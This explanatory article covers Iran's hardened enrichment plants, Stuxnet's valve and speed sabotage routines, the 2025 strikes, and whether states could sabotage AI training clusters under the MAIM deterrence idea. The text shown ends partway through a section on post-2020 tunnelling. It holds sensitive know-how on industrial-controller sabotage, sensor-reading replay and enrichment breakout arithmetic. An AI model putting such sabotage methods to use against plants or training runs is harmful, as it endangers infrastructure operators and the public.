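# Iran's hardened enrichment sites, the 2025 strikes, and what they show about attacks on AI data centers

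## Iran's enrichment plants and the comparison with AI data centers

Uranium enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel for power reactors and, if carried further, into the explosive material for nuclear bombs. Iran has enriched uranium since the 2000s and put its main plants underground to protect them from attack. Malicious software called Stuxnet still broke machines at the Natanz plant. Sabotage that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the same site in 2020 and 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and two other sites in June 2025.

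In military planning, hardening means making a fixed site more difficult to destroy, such as by burying it, reinforcing its structures, or protecting its entrances and supplies. Few hardened sites have faced as many kinds of attack as Iran's enrichment sites, so some strategists cite them when asking whether states could or would attack the data centers that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

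### Enrichment, and why the last step is short

Natural uranium contains two main isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. It is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most reactors and to about 90% for weapons.

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which requires uranium in gas form. The operator first converts uranium oxide into a fluoride, as the World Nuclear Association describes in *Uranium Enrichment*. The gas then goes into a centrifuge, a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, that the spin pushes the slightly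 heavier uranium-238 molecules toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each one passes its enriched gas forward to the next and its depleted gas back to the one before. Iran's first production cascades had 164 centrifuges each, according to *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025), a chronology by the nonproliferation research project Iran Watch.

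The effort of enrichment comes in separative work units (SWU), a quantity that depends only on the uranium-235 shares in the feed, the product and the waste, whatever machine does the sorting. The feed a plant needs follows from simple bookkeeping, since no atoms disappear:

feed ÷ product = (product share − waste share) ÷ (feed share − waste share)

Holdren works out several cases, all with 0.3% of uranium-235 left in the waste.

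| Starting material | Product | Feed per kg of product | Work per kg of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5% | 11.75 kg | 7.29 SWU |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 93% | 232 kg | 202 SWU |
| 5% | 93% | 19.7 kg | 58.0 SWU |
| 60% | 93% | 1.55 kg | 5.3 SWU |

The last row reflects how little uranium-238 is left to remove once uranium reaches 60%. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. If none of the seven is lost, the plant reaches 5% by removing 860 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 140 atoms. At 20% there are 35 atoms left, at 60% about 12, and at 90% about 8. Going from 60% to 90% therefore means removing about four more atoms, after the plant has removed 988. The nonproliferation group NTI estimates in *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) that reaching 5% takes 70% of the effort, and Holdren's figures give 71%. He calculates that uranium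 at 60% is 97% of the way to 93%.

This is why governments worry so much about Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Holdren estimates that enriching 440 kg further would take roughly 1,500 SWU and yield about 283 kg of 93% uranium, enough for 11 to 14 simple implosion weapons. He puts Iran's total capacity before the June 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. At the lower figure, the further enrichment would take about nine days.

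Those numbers are theoretical. Iran would also have to rearrange cascades, turn the gas into metal and build the weapon, and Holdren reports respectable estimates of a month to a year for the fabrication alone. His more important calculation for hardening is that even if strikes destroyed 99% of Iran's 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges, Iran could use the rest and a quarter of its stockpile of 60% enriched uranium to make enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months.

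### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

The arithmetic of enrichment explains how the three sites divided the work. Natanz, about 140 miles south of Tehran, did most of the early enrichment. It has three underground buildings, two of which can hold around 50,000 centrifuges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that when inspectors visited the main underground plant in late May 2025, 82 cascades were enriching natural uranium to up to 5%. A smaller pilot plant at Natanz, partly above ground, also made some uranium enriched to 60%.

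Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, an estimated 260 feet (80 meters) below the surface. Iran used it mainly for the later steps of enrichment. Inspectors found about 1,040 old-model centrifuges there raising uranium from 5% to 20%, and about 350 newer ones taking it from 20% to 60%. In December 2024 Iran had begun feeding the newer machines 20% material instead of 5%, and this alone raised Fordow's output of 60% uranium to more than 34 kg a month. Between early February and mid-May 2025 Fordow produced 166.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, compared with 19.2 kg at the Natanz pilot plant. So a few hundred machines in the plant that was hardest to bomb were producing most of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium.

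Isfahan was used mainly for uranium chemistry and storage. Its conversion plant turned natural uranium into the gas that Natanz and Fordow needed, and it housed equipment for making uranium metal, which a bomb requires. In May 2025 inspectors found that equipment ready to run but with no nuclear material in it. Isfahan also has a complex of tunnels in which Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The conversion buildings and the tunnels were separate enough that an attacker could destroy either and leave the other intact.

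### Timeline

- August 2002: The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed the secret plant at Natanz.
- September 2009: The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery of Fordow, which, the Taipei Times (2012) noted, Iran had disclosed to the IAEA days earlier.
- 2010: Computer-security researchers discovered Stuxnet.
- 14 July 2015: Iran and six world powers agreed on a deal that limited Iranian enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.
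- 8 May 2018: President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, and a year later Iran began to drop its own commitments.
- 2 July 2020: An explosion tore apart a centrifuge production plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel.
- 11 April 2021: A second attack hit Natanz, again probably Israel's work according to Gulf News' *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, an Associated Press chronology; five days later Iran began enriching to 60%.
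- 13 to 24 June 2025: Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel began a new war on Iran, which again included attacks on nuclear sites.

That war has not formally ended. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that soon unraveled, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 4 December, CBS News's *Live Updates* quoted Trump as saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense."

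No one from outside Iran has checked the bombed plants either. In November 2026 the IAEA was still asking for access and could not say what had become of the 60% stockpile, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused any visit until the war is over. Khaleej Times, in *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026), quoted him as saying that the request was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry." Inspections would be valuable for that purpose, because without them estimates of the damage underground rest on satellite pictures, intelligence and the word of governments with a stake in the answer.

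### Training clusters and the reasons for comparing them

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. Training the largest models takes a training cluster, a large group of specialized chips in one or a few data centers that all work on the same model. The chips must constantly exchange results during training, so developers link them with very fast connections and usually keep them close together, with heavy supplies of power and cooling. When training ends, the developer has the weights in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips elsewhere.

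AI data centers resemble enrichment plants in several ways. Both are expensive and rely on equipment that few suppliers can make. Both sit in known buildings with pipes, cables and power lines, so their owners cannot easily move them when a threat appears. A handful of sites did nearly all of Iran's enrichment, and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers. Some governments also believe, or fear, that what these facilities produce could decide which country is stronger. Enrichment gave Iran the option of a bomb, which Holdren counts among several likely motives for the program, along with fuel for reactors. AI data centers could produce systems that would transform a country's economy and its weapons.

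The proposal that has done most to link Iran's enrichment plants with AI data centers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them. The threats include spying, hidden tampering, open cyberattacks on cooling and power, and missile strikes on data centers, although the three consider missile strikes probably unnecessary. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could strike first without being destroyed in return.

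Hendrycks and his co-authors use nuclear history for two purposes. When they discuss smuggling, they want governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium. When they discuss sabotage, they liken a hidden attack on a training run to Stuxnet, which makes the chips resemble centrifuges. On that reading, the closest thing to Iran's 60% stockpile is the file of weights, which is small, can be moved elsewhere, and can survive the destruction of the building.

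The comparison is inexact in two ways. Once the 60% material exists, a few hundred centrifuges can finish the enrichment for a bomb, but nobody trains a leading AI model on a few hundred chips. Enrichment also needs far less electricity than a large training cluster. On Holdren's figures for modern commercial machines, enriching the fuel for a large power reactor takes a steady 1.7 to 2.5 megawatts. Both differences suggest that an AI facility would be harder to hide or split up than the last stage of Iran's enrichment, but they are little help in judging how well it would withstand a bomb.

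Hendrycks and colleagues think that states should not fortify their data centers, partly because of the cost and partly because a protected project would frighten rivals into acting early. Iran, by contrast, kept hardening its enrichment plants for two decades. What did that hardening achieve against cyberattacks and bombs, and would it achieve the same for an AI facility?

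## Stuxnet: sabotage by software at Natanz

Iran built the main plant at Natanz underground and kept its control computers off the internet. Neither precaution stopped Stuxnet, because a person could carry it into the plant on a laptop or a USB stick, probably without knowing it was there.

Stuxnet was a program that copied itself between Windows computers until it found one that engineers used to set up a particular kind of industrial controller. A controller is a small, rugged computer that opens valves and sets motor speeds. It has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its instructions on an ordinary PC and load them onto it. Stuxnet added its own instructions to theirs, which made the controllers strain the centrifuges.

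Most of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from people who took its code apart. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the security company Symantec, describes the versions that spread in 2009 and 2010. A later Symantec report, *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), analyzes an older version. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, compares the code with photographs and film of the plant. In June 2012, the New York Times reporter David Sanger, drawing on interviews with officials, described Stuxnet as part of a secret American and Israeli campaign called Olympic Games.

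### How it reached the controllers

The attackers needed the plant's designs before they could write useful code, because engineers configure every controller differently. Falliere and colleagues suggest that an insider or earlier spyware stole the designs.

The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, when somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. It spread only through the project files in which engineers keep controller instructions, infecting a computer when someone opened an infected file there with the manufacturer's software. Langner thinks the attackers could at that stage reach the equipment of people with authorized access to the plant.

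The versions that appeared from June 2009 spread far more aggressively. They moved through office networks and on USB sticks, exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and carried digital certificates stolen from two companies so that Windows would accept them as legitimate software. Langner's explanation is that the attackers had lost their direct route and needed the program to reach its target by spreading on its own. Falliere and colleagues traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. One of the five was infected only twelve hours after the program's makers finished building it.

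From there it could pass from machine to machine inside a company, and finally by USB stick onto a laptop that never connected to an outside network. Langner considers contractors the weak point. Their security was worse than the plant's, and they had good reason to plug their equipment into its controllers. They also had other clients, which is how Stuxnet spread beyond the plant. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

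Nearly all of those computers suffered no physical damage, because Stuxnet checked what it had reached before acting. The older version looked for valve and sensor labels that matched the numbering of modules and cascades at Natanz. The later version looked for at least 33 power units of the type that sets a centrifuge motor's speed, from two specific manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.

The attackers could not control the program once it was inside an isolated network, so they had to build every decision into it beforehand. Langner points out that they could not have called it off either, because nothing in the code would remove the hostile instructions from a controller that already had them.

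### The valve routine

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The older one turned Iran's own safety equipment against the centrifuges.

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, copied a European design from around 1970 and broke often. Iran coped by building replacements faster than centrifuges failed and by fitting each centrifuge with three fast-acting valves. When a sensor picked up dangerous vibration, the valves closed and cut that centrifuge off while the rest of the cascade kept running. But gas pressure rises when too many centrifuges in one stage are cut off, so Iran's engineers added an exhaust valve to each stage to release the excess gas.

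McDonald and colleagues describe how the older Stuxnet used these valves in a cycle. The program waited until the plant was running steadily, and one of its tests was that some cascade had been operating for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. It then took 21 snapshots of the sensor readings, one second apart, and played them back in a loop so that the control room kept seeing normal operation. Meanwhile, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, choosing them partly at random, but left the valves open on all 24 in the stage where fresh gas came in.

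Gas kept flowing into the remaining 54 machines, and Langner thinks it had no way out. He believes the program also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that high pressure registered as normal and the exhaust valves stayed shut. Once the pressure had risen by a set amount, or after about two hours at most, the program opened other valves, apparently to empty the cascade, and went back to waiting. It did this to six of the 18 cascades in a module.

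A modest rise in pressure matters because uranium hexafluoride gas solidifies quite easily. The Institute for Science and International Security, a nonproliferation research group in Washington, estimated in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that the pressure at the wall of an IR-1 is normally 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760) and that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr at room temperature. One of the program's signals to stop was a fivefold rise in pressure near the feed stage. A fivefold rise from 20 to 30 torr would reach 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes the solidifying point. Solid uranium hexafluoride sticking unevenly to the wall would make the rotor wobble and perhaps crash. The Institute thought an attack might break up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18% of them, if the feed stage survived.

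The attackers could have caused much more damage by letting the pressure climb. Langner calculates that this would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller, but he says Iran's engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The program monitored pressure and vibration closely and stopped early. He concludes that it was meant to wear out rotors so that they failed sooner, at a plant where failures were already routine.

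### The speed routine

The later attack targeted different controllers, which set the speed of the centrifuge motors. An IR-1 normally runs at up to 1,064 revolutions per second. Stuxnet commanded a speed of 1,410 revolutions per second for 15 minutes, then restored normal operation. About 27 days later, it commanded the centrifuges to slow to 2 revolutions per second and speed back up, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the sequence started over.

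At 1,410 hertz, the rotor is close to breaking apart. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a preliminary assessment for the Institute, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that the rotor wall would move at 443 meters per second at that frequency, against a limit of 440 to 450 for its aluminum tube. Stress in the wall grows with the square of its speed, so spinning a third faster raises the stress by about three-quarters.

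The rotors may never have got that fast. The code raised the speed by 0.3525 revolutions per second every second, which adds about 317 in 15 minutes. A centrifuge starting at 1,064 revolutions per second would reach only 1,381. Iran often ran its machines at 1,007 to spare them, and from there the peak would be 1,324. Albright and colleagues thought that even these speeds might shake a rotor to pieces, because a long rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds. The slowdown posed a similar danger, since an IR-1 passes through several such speeds on its way down and again on its way up.

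Only the valve routine replayed readings. Popular accounts often attribute the replay to the second attack, on the speed, which Langner calls the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet. During the speed attack, the program suspended the controller's normal instructions, so the controller stopped updating the speed stored in its memory. Any screen that used that stored value would have kept showing the last normal speed. According to Albright and colleagues, the program also switched off the power units' own warnings.

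The speed routine was a cruder deception. Langner notes that staff in the hall could probably have heard 164 centrifuges wind down and start up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The routine also left the valve protection working, so the plant could still cut off centrifuges as they failed. He thinks the program's makers had become less worried about discovery. A small Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010.

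### What broke, and what the plant produced

No outsider has inspected the controllers at Natanz for Stuxnet, so estimates of its effect rely on reports from IAEA inspectors, who visited regularly and recorded how many cascades were running. Albright and colleagues inferred from these reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was 11–12% of the 8,692 then installed, or roughly six cascades.

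Officials close to the IAEA said that IR-1 centrifuges could fail at a rate of 10% a year even in normal times. At a plant with about 8,700 centrifuges, that is about 870 a year, or some 220 in three months. A loss of 1,000 within a few months was therefore well above normal, but only slightly more than Iran might have expected to replace in a year.

The damage showed up in one part of the plant, a module called A26. The older module, A24, ran almost undisturbed.

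| Date of count | A24 cascades enriching | A26 cascades enriching | A26 cascades under vacuum but not enriching | A26 cascades out of use | Total enriching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

The dates are consistent with sabotage by Stuxnet. The first infections Symantec recorded were in late June and early July 2009, when 12 of A26's cascades were enriching, and that number had halved by November. Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago."

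Even as Iran disconnected 11 cascades between November 2009 and February 2010, the plant made low-enriched uranium significantly faster than before, and it held that rate for months afterward. Judging by the table, the 11 seem to have come mostly from the 12 that were already spinning without producing anything, so disconnecting them reduced output little at the time. The 23 cascades still enriching made low-enriched uranium faster than 28 had in the summer.

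The strain on the plant may also have reduced its efficiency. Albright and colleagues found that after February 2010 Iran used more gas to produce each kilogram of enriched uranium, a sign that the machines were working inefficiently, and that output remained far below what the IR-1 design should allow. Iran also briefly stopped all enrichment in mid-November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was the cause, but Iran gave no reason.

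There is also some evidence of the earlier valve attack. The Institute found that output per centrifuge fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009 and then recovered, while the number of machines enriching stayed about the same. In the plant's first phase, which began around 2007, up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed, close to the 18% that the Institute had calculated for a valve attack. The Institute called its conclusion preliminary and said incompetent operation could also explain the crashes.

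The same caution applies to the thousand centrifuges. A batch of badly made parts could have ruined module A26, although it would be odd for them to take so long to fail. The IAEA did not know which power units the plant used, so Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the two makes Stuxnet targeted. Langner, who has no doubt about the target, concedes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. But Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges."

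### Did it buy time?

World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cites a January 2011 New York Times report that Stuxnet had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's nuclear work. Langner estimated the setback at two years, though he doubts that history will remember Stuxnet as a heavy blow to the program. He also thought that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges operating and another 5,000 in stock.

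The output figures do not show a two-year delay. In modules A24 and A26, about 24 of 36 cascades were enriching from November 2009 to August 2010. If Stuxnet alone kept the other 12 idle, and they would have worked as well as the rest, Iran lost a third of ten months' potential production, or a little over three months' worth. This rough upper estimate for the two modules excludes losses from worn machines that kept running. It also excludes any delay to a third module, A28, which Iran might have started sooner with fewer problems elsewhere, although A28 was already installed and unused before the breakages began.

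The Institute had come to a similar view by February 2011. In a report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of centrifuges, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. A diplomat with access to the IAEA's reports similarly told the Washington Post that Iran had replaced the broken machines quickly and was working hard to keep output steady, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

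In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and judged that the 2009 version had been neither very effective nor well timed. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, her reasons were that it made Iran more careful about protecting its plants and that the world, believing in a major setback, left Iran "to progress quietly."

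Production did not fall while the centrifuges were being replaced, which supports her first point. She accepts that growth might otherwise have been faster, and production records cannot show whether it would have been. Her claim that Iran benefited overall is harder to test because it depends on what Iran and its opponents would have done without Stuxnet. Iran did become more guarded, and the attackers of 2020 and 2021 used explosions, but neither fact proves that Stuxnet made a later cyberattack impossible.

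The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a more moderate conclusion in 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, quotes him as saying that "at best" Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself." Cato also cites the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. The stock grew almost tenfold, so any slowdown was temporary. If Stuxnet did slow the plant's total output, it more likely did so during the dip of late 2008 and early 2009 than during the winter when the thousand centrifuges were removed.

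Lindsay thought Stuxnet showed how hard it is to turn code into a weapon. He argued that this difficulty favors strong states and makes defense more feasible than people assume. Many people had instead taken Stuxnet as proof that software lets weak states strike strong ones cheaply.

The cost of Stuxnet is part of the same dispute. Falliere and colleagues at Symantec guessed that it took five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. That is very cheap compared with an air raid, but it covers only writing the code, and they made the guess before Symantec had found the older version. The attackers had registered the first control servers in November 2005, four and a half years before the last known version. Langner is also certain that they tested the program on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, which few governments could build.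 He reasons that empty centrifuges would have behaved differently.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also thought that expense probably did not drive the decisions, because each side valued what was at stake at around a hundred times its costs. Her cost comparison is consistent with the output figures. Iran's main expense was a thousand centrifuges of a kind that it already made in bulk.

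The claim of low risk is better supported. Langner observes that an attack like Stuxnet puts no forces in danger and causes less collateral damage than a conventional one, and the infections of computers elsewhere were mostly a nuisance to their owners. Albright and colleagues worried that, in the longer term, hostile states would feel entitled to respond with cyberattacks of their own and might adapt the code to attack power grids. Iran and anyone else who studied Stuxnet could learn from it.

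### Tampering with a training run

Hendrycks and his co-authors had AI training runs in mind as targets when they cited Stuxnet. How much of the Natanz experience applies to a training run depends on the attacker's goal.

Breaking an AI training run outright would achieve little. Chips and connections in a large cluster fail often enough that developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model. After a failure, they load the latest copy and continue, losing only the work done since it was saved and the time spent on repairs. Iran's stock of spare centrifuges similarly helped Natanz recover from breakdowns.

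Hidden interference is more worrying, because training is unpredictable. Developers cannot say in advance exactly how capable a model will be, and a new method may disappoint for reasons nobody ever finds. A modest loss of quality could pass for bad luck, as broken centrifuges did at Natanz, where the screens showed a few failed machines on any normal day. Every copy of the model saved after the tampering began would carry the damage, so the developers would have to work out when it started and go back to an earlier copy. The later they found the tampering, the more computing they would lose.

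Still, AI developers are better placed to notice sabotage than Iran's engineers were. They test a model while it is training, and they can repeat part of the calculation on other machines and compare the results. They also change their software and methods far more often than an enrichment plant changes its piping, so an attacker would have to keep adapting. Langner says the valve attack fitted Natanz so closely that a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade would have made it useless, and Iran did later make such changes.

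The attacker would also struggle to find out whether the sabotage had worked. The IAEA counted centrifuges at Natanz every few months and its findings became public, yet experts were still arguing three years later about whether Stuxnet had done much. No inspectors publish figures on training runs, so if a rival's model turned out worse than expected, the attacker might not know whether the sabotage was the cause.

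A data center's power and cooling equipment is physically more like Natanz. It depends on industrial controllers, and outside contractors often have access to it. Langner expected copycats to attack ordinary infrastructure of this sort, which is far easier to study than a secret enrichment plant because it uses standard products from a handful of suppliers. But operators would be unlikely to mistake a cooling failure for bad luck for long, and the developers would still have saved copies of their models.

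A delay might matter more in AI. Langner thought that Iran was building up its stock patiently in 2010, so a few months hardly mattered to it. Two developers racing to be first with a powerful system might care a great deal about three months. Even an effect the size of Stuxnet's would then be worth having, if the attacker could produce it at the right moment. Barzashka's complaint about the timing of the 2009 version suggests that this is difficult.

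Secrecy is a further problem for MAIM, which relies on deterrence. Stuxnet's makers wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves for the failures. But a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck has no reason not to start another, so the saboteur has to let it find out at some point. Once it does, it will search its systems and try to shut the attacker out, as Iran did in 2010, when its national telecommunications company blocked traffic to the servers the attackers had been using to update the program. Langner suspects that the Americans saw an advantage in being found out, since it showed other countries what their software could do, but gaining that advantage meant giving up the operation.

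## Fordow's depth and the bomb built to reach it

Iran was preparing for air attack years before Stuxnet damaged equipment at Natanz. In October 2009, a month after Western leaders announced the discovery of Fordow, Iran explained the plant in a letter to the IAEA. Iran wrote that Natanz was under threat of attack, so its atomic energy organization had asked the Passive Defence Organization, which prepares protected sites, for a place to put a "contingency enrichment plant." The plant would allow enrichment to continue if Natanz were bombed.

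### Why a small plant was enough

Inspectors had visited Fordow in the two days before the letter and found a plant in an advanced stage of construction, but without centrifuges. Its two halls had room for 16 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges, while Natanz could hold about 50,000. *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*, an early analysis of the 2025 strikes by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Fordow's underground area as about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square meters), less than a soccer field.

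Iran said it received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and began building then. The IAEA had satellite pictures of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and it told Iran that its account needed further clarification.

The Nuclear Archive, a set of documents that Israel seized in Tehran in early 2018, supports the earlier date. Albright, Pabian and Stricker conclude from it in *Summary of Report* that Iran began the plant by 2002 as part of the Amad Plan, a secret program to make five nuclear weapons. Fordow was to take low-enriched uranium from a larger plant and enrich it to weapons grade, making enough for one or two bombs a year.

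Such a small plant could matter because it could start with uranium that was already enriched. By Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges can make about three and a half times as much 93% uranium from 5% material as from natural uranium. They also need less than a tenth as much feed, which is easier to bring through a tunnel. Albright and his co-authors similarly say that starting from 3% material would roughly triple Fordow's output.

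In 2009, inspectors also found it suspicious that Iranian workers in one of the two halls were stripping out newly installed pipes and cutting away rock to make more space for the equipment that feeds gas into the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens for heating the gas containers. Some inspectors thought the hall had been meant for highly enriched uranium, which plants handle in small containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction. Albright and colleagues find this persuasive, though they acknowledge that others disagree and that some evidence contradicts it. Iran has always denied that this was the hall's purpose.

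By 2025 Natanz and Fordow were dividing the work much as the archive had planned, although Fordow stopped at 60% rather than 90%.

### How deep, and for whom

Most published estimates of Fordow's depth are similar. *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*, from Stanford University's research center CISAC, gives 80 to 90 meters. NPR's science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel put it at nearly 90 meters in Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), and the Emirati newspaper The National (2025) at 80 to 100. Another article in The National claimed that a bomb would have to penetrate 500 meters if dropped from directly overhead, but only about 100 meters if it came in at an angle. The 500-meter figure is far higher than the others, but the point about angles is reasonable because the shortest path to a hall under a mountainside is not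 necessarily straight down.

Israeli bombs could not get through that much rock, and Israeli leaders treated Fordow's completion as a deadline. In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, told CNN that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's program. The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reported him saying that Iran was entering "a zone of immunity" by spreading its work over more sites with more hidden parts. He later described this zone as the point at which more centrifuges, more sites and better protection would leave Israel unable to carry out a precise attack.

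The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Barak's test moved the red line. The line had been an order from Iran's supreme leader to build a weapon, and Barak accepted that the leader had not given one. Under Barak's test, Israel might have to attack before any such order, because by the time it came an attack might be impossible.

Barak was worried partly about independence. In a Daily Telegraph interview quoted by the Jewish Press, he said he feared that Fordow would become invulnerable to Israel's air force, which would force Israel to rely on others. He expected the zone to begin late in 2012. According to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu repeatedly suggested in 2011 and 2012 that Israel might soon attack by itself, and officials in Washington feared a regional war. In a memoir excerpt in Tablet, Barak describes his astonishment when Gabi Ashkenazi,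 who had led the armed forces, suggested that Israel was not yet ready for such an attack.

Israel did not attack in 2012, and its deadline passed. But Barak was wrong to say that *no one* would be able to act. In June 2025 Israel bombed other Iranian nuclear sites and left the hall at Fordow to American bombers. By digging to 80 or 90 meters, Iran had probably made the United States the only country that could attack Fordow with conventional bombs.

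### What rock stops and what it cannot

When a bomb explodes on the surface, most of its energy goes into the air, because rock is much denser and stiffer than air and reflects most of the blast. The rest weakens as it travels through the ground. In uniform rock, a shock wave from a small source spreads over a growing area, so at 80 meters it covers 64 times the area it covered at 10 meters. Rock also absorbs energy as it cracks and grinds. Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist at Berkeley, told Michigan Public that such shocks fade quickly and that Fordow's position under the mountain's ridge probably maximized this protection. Gaps and fractures also scatter the blast.

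Setting off a bomb below the surface greatly strengthens the shock in the ground, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study by a committee that included Jeanloz. Armies therefore want bombs that dig into the ground, even when the bombs cannot reach the target.

Still, a plant inside a mountain needs openings. Staff and gas containers enter through tunnels, and Fordow had six entrances. It also has at least one ventilation shaft to the surface for fresh air. Iran tried to hide some of this. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso identified a service structure above one end of the centrifuge hall that was visible in satellite images only briefly in late 2009, before workers covered it with earth.

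The electricity also came from outside. In 2009 IAEA inspectors saw a separate utilities building with transformers and water chillers. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow*, the tunnels were too small for everything a centrifuge plant needs, so a support area above ground was to be expected. Fordow also depended on Natanz to assemble centrifuges and clean contaminated equipment.

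After Israel destroyed the electrical equipment at Natanz in June 2025, Albright and Faragasso thought the power cut alone had probably damaged centrifuges in the underground halls. When a centrifuge loses power, its rotor slows down through speeds at which it shakes violently. Stuxnet had deliberately put rotors through those speeds.

In the days before the American attack on Fordow, Iran filled the tunnel entrances with rock and sand. This would have made a ground raid harder and kept toxic material inside if a bomb got through. It also shut out the workers needed to run or repair the plant. An operator can protect a buried factory this way for a while, but cannot use it normally until it reopens the tunnels.

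### Deeper tunnels after the sabotage of 2020 and 2021

The next round of digging followed attacks on the workshops that supplied the centrifuges. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the above-ground building at Natanz where Iran assembled them. Albright and Faragasso attribute the attack to Israel. That year Ali Akbar Salehi, still head of Iran's atomic energy organization, announced work on an underground replacement nearby, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

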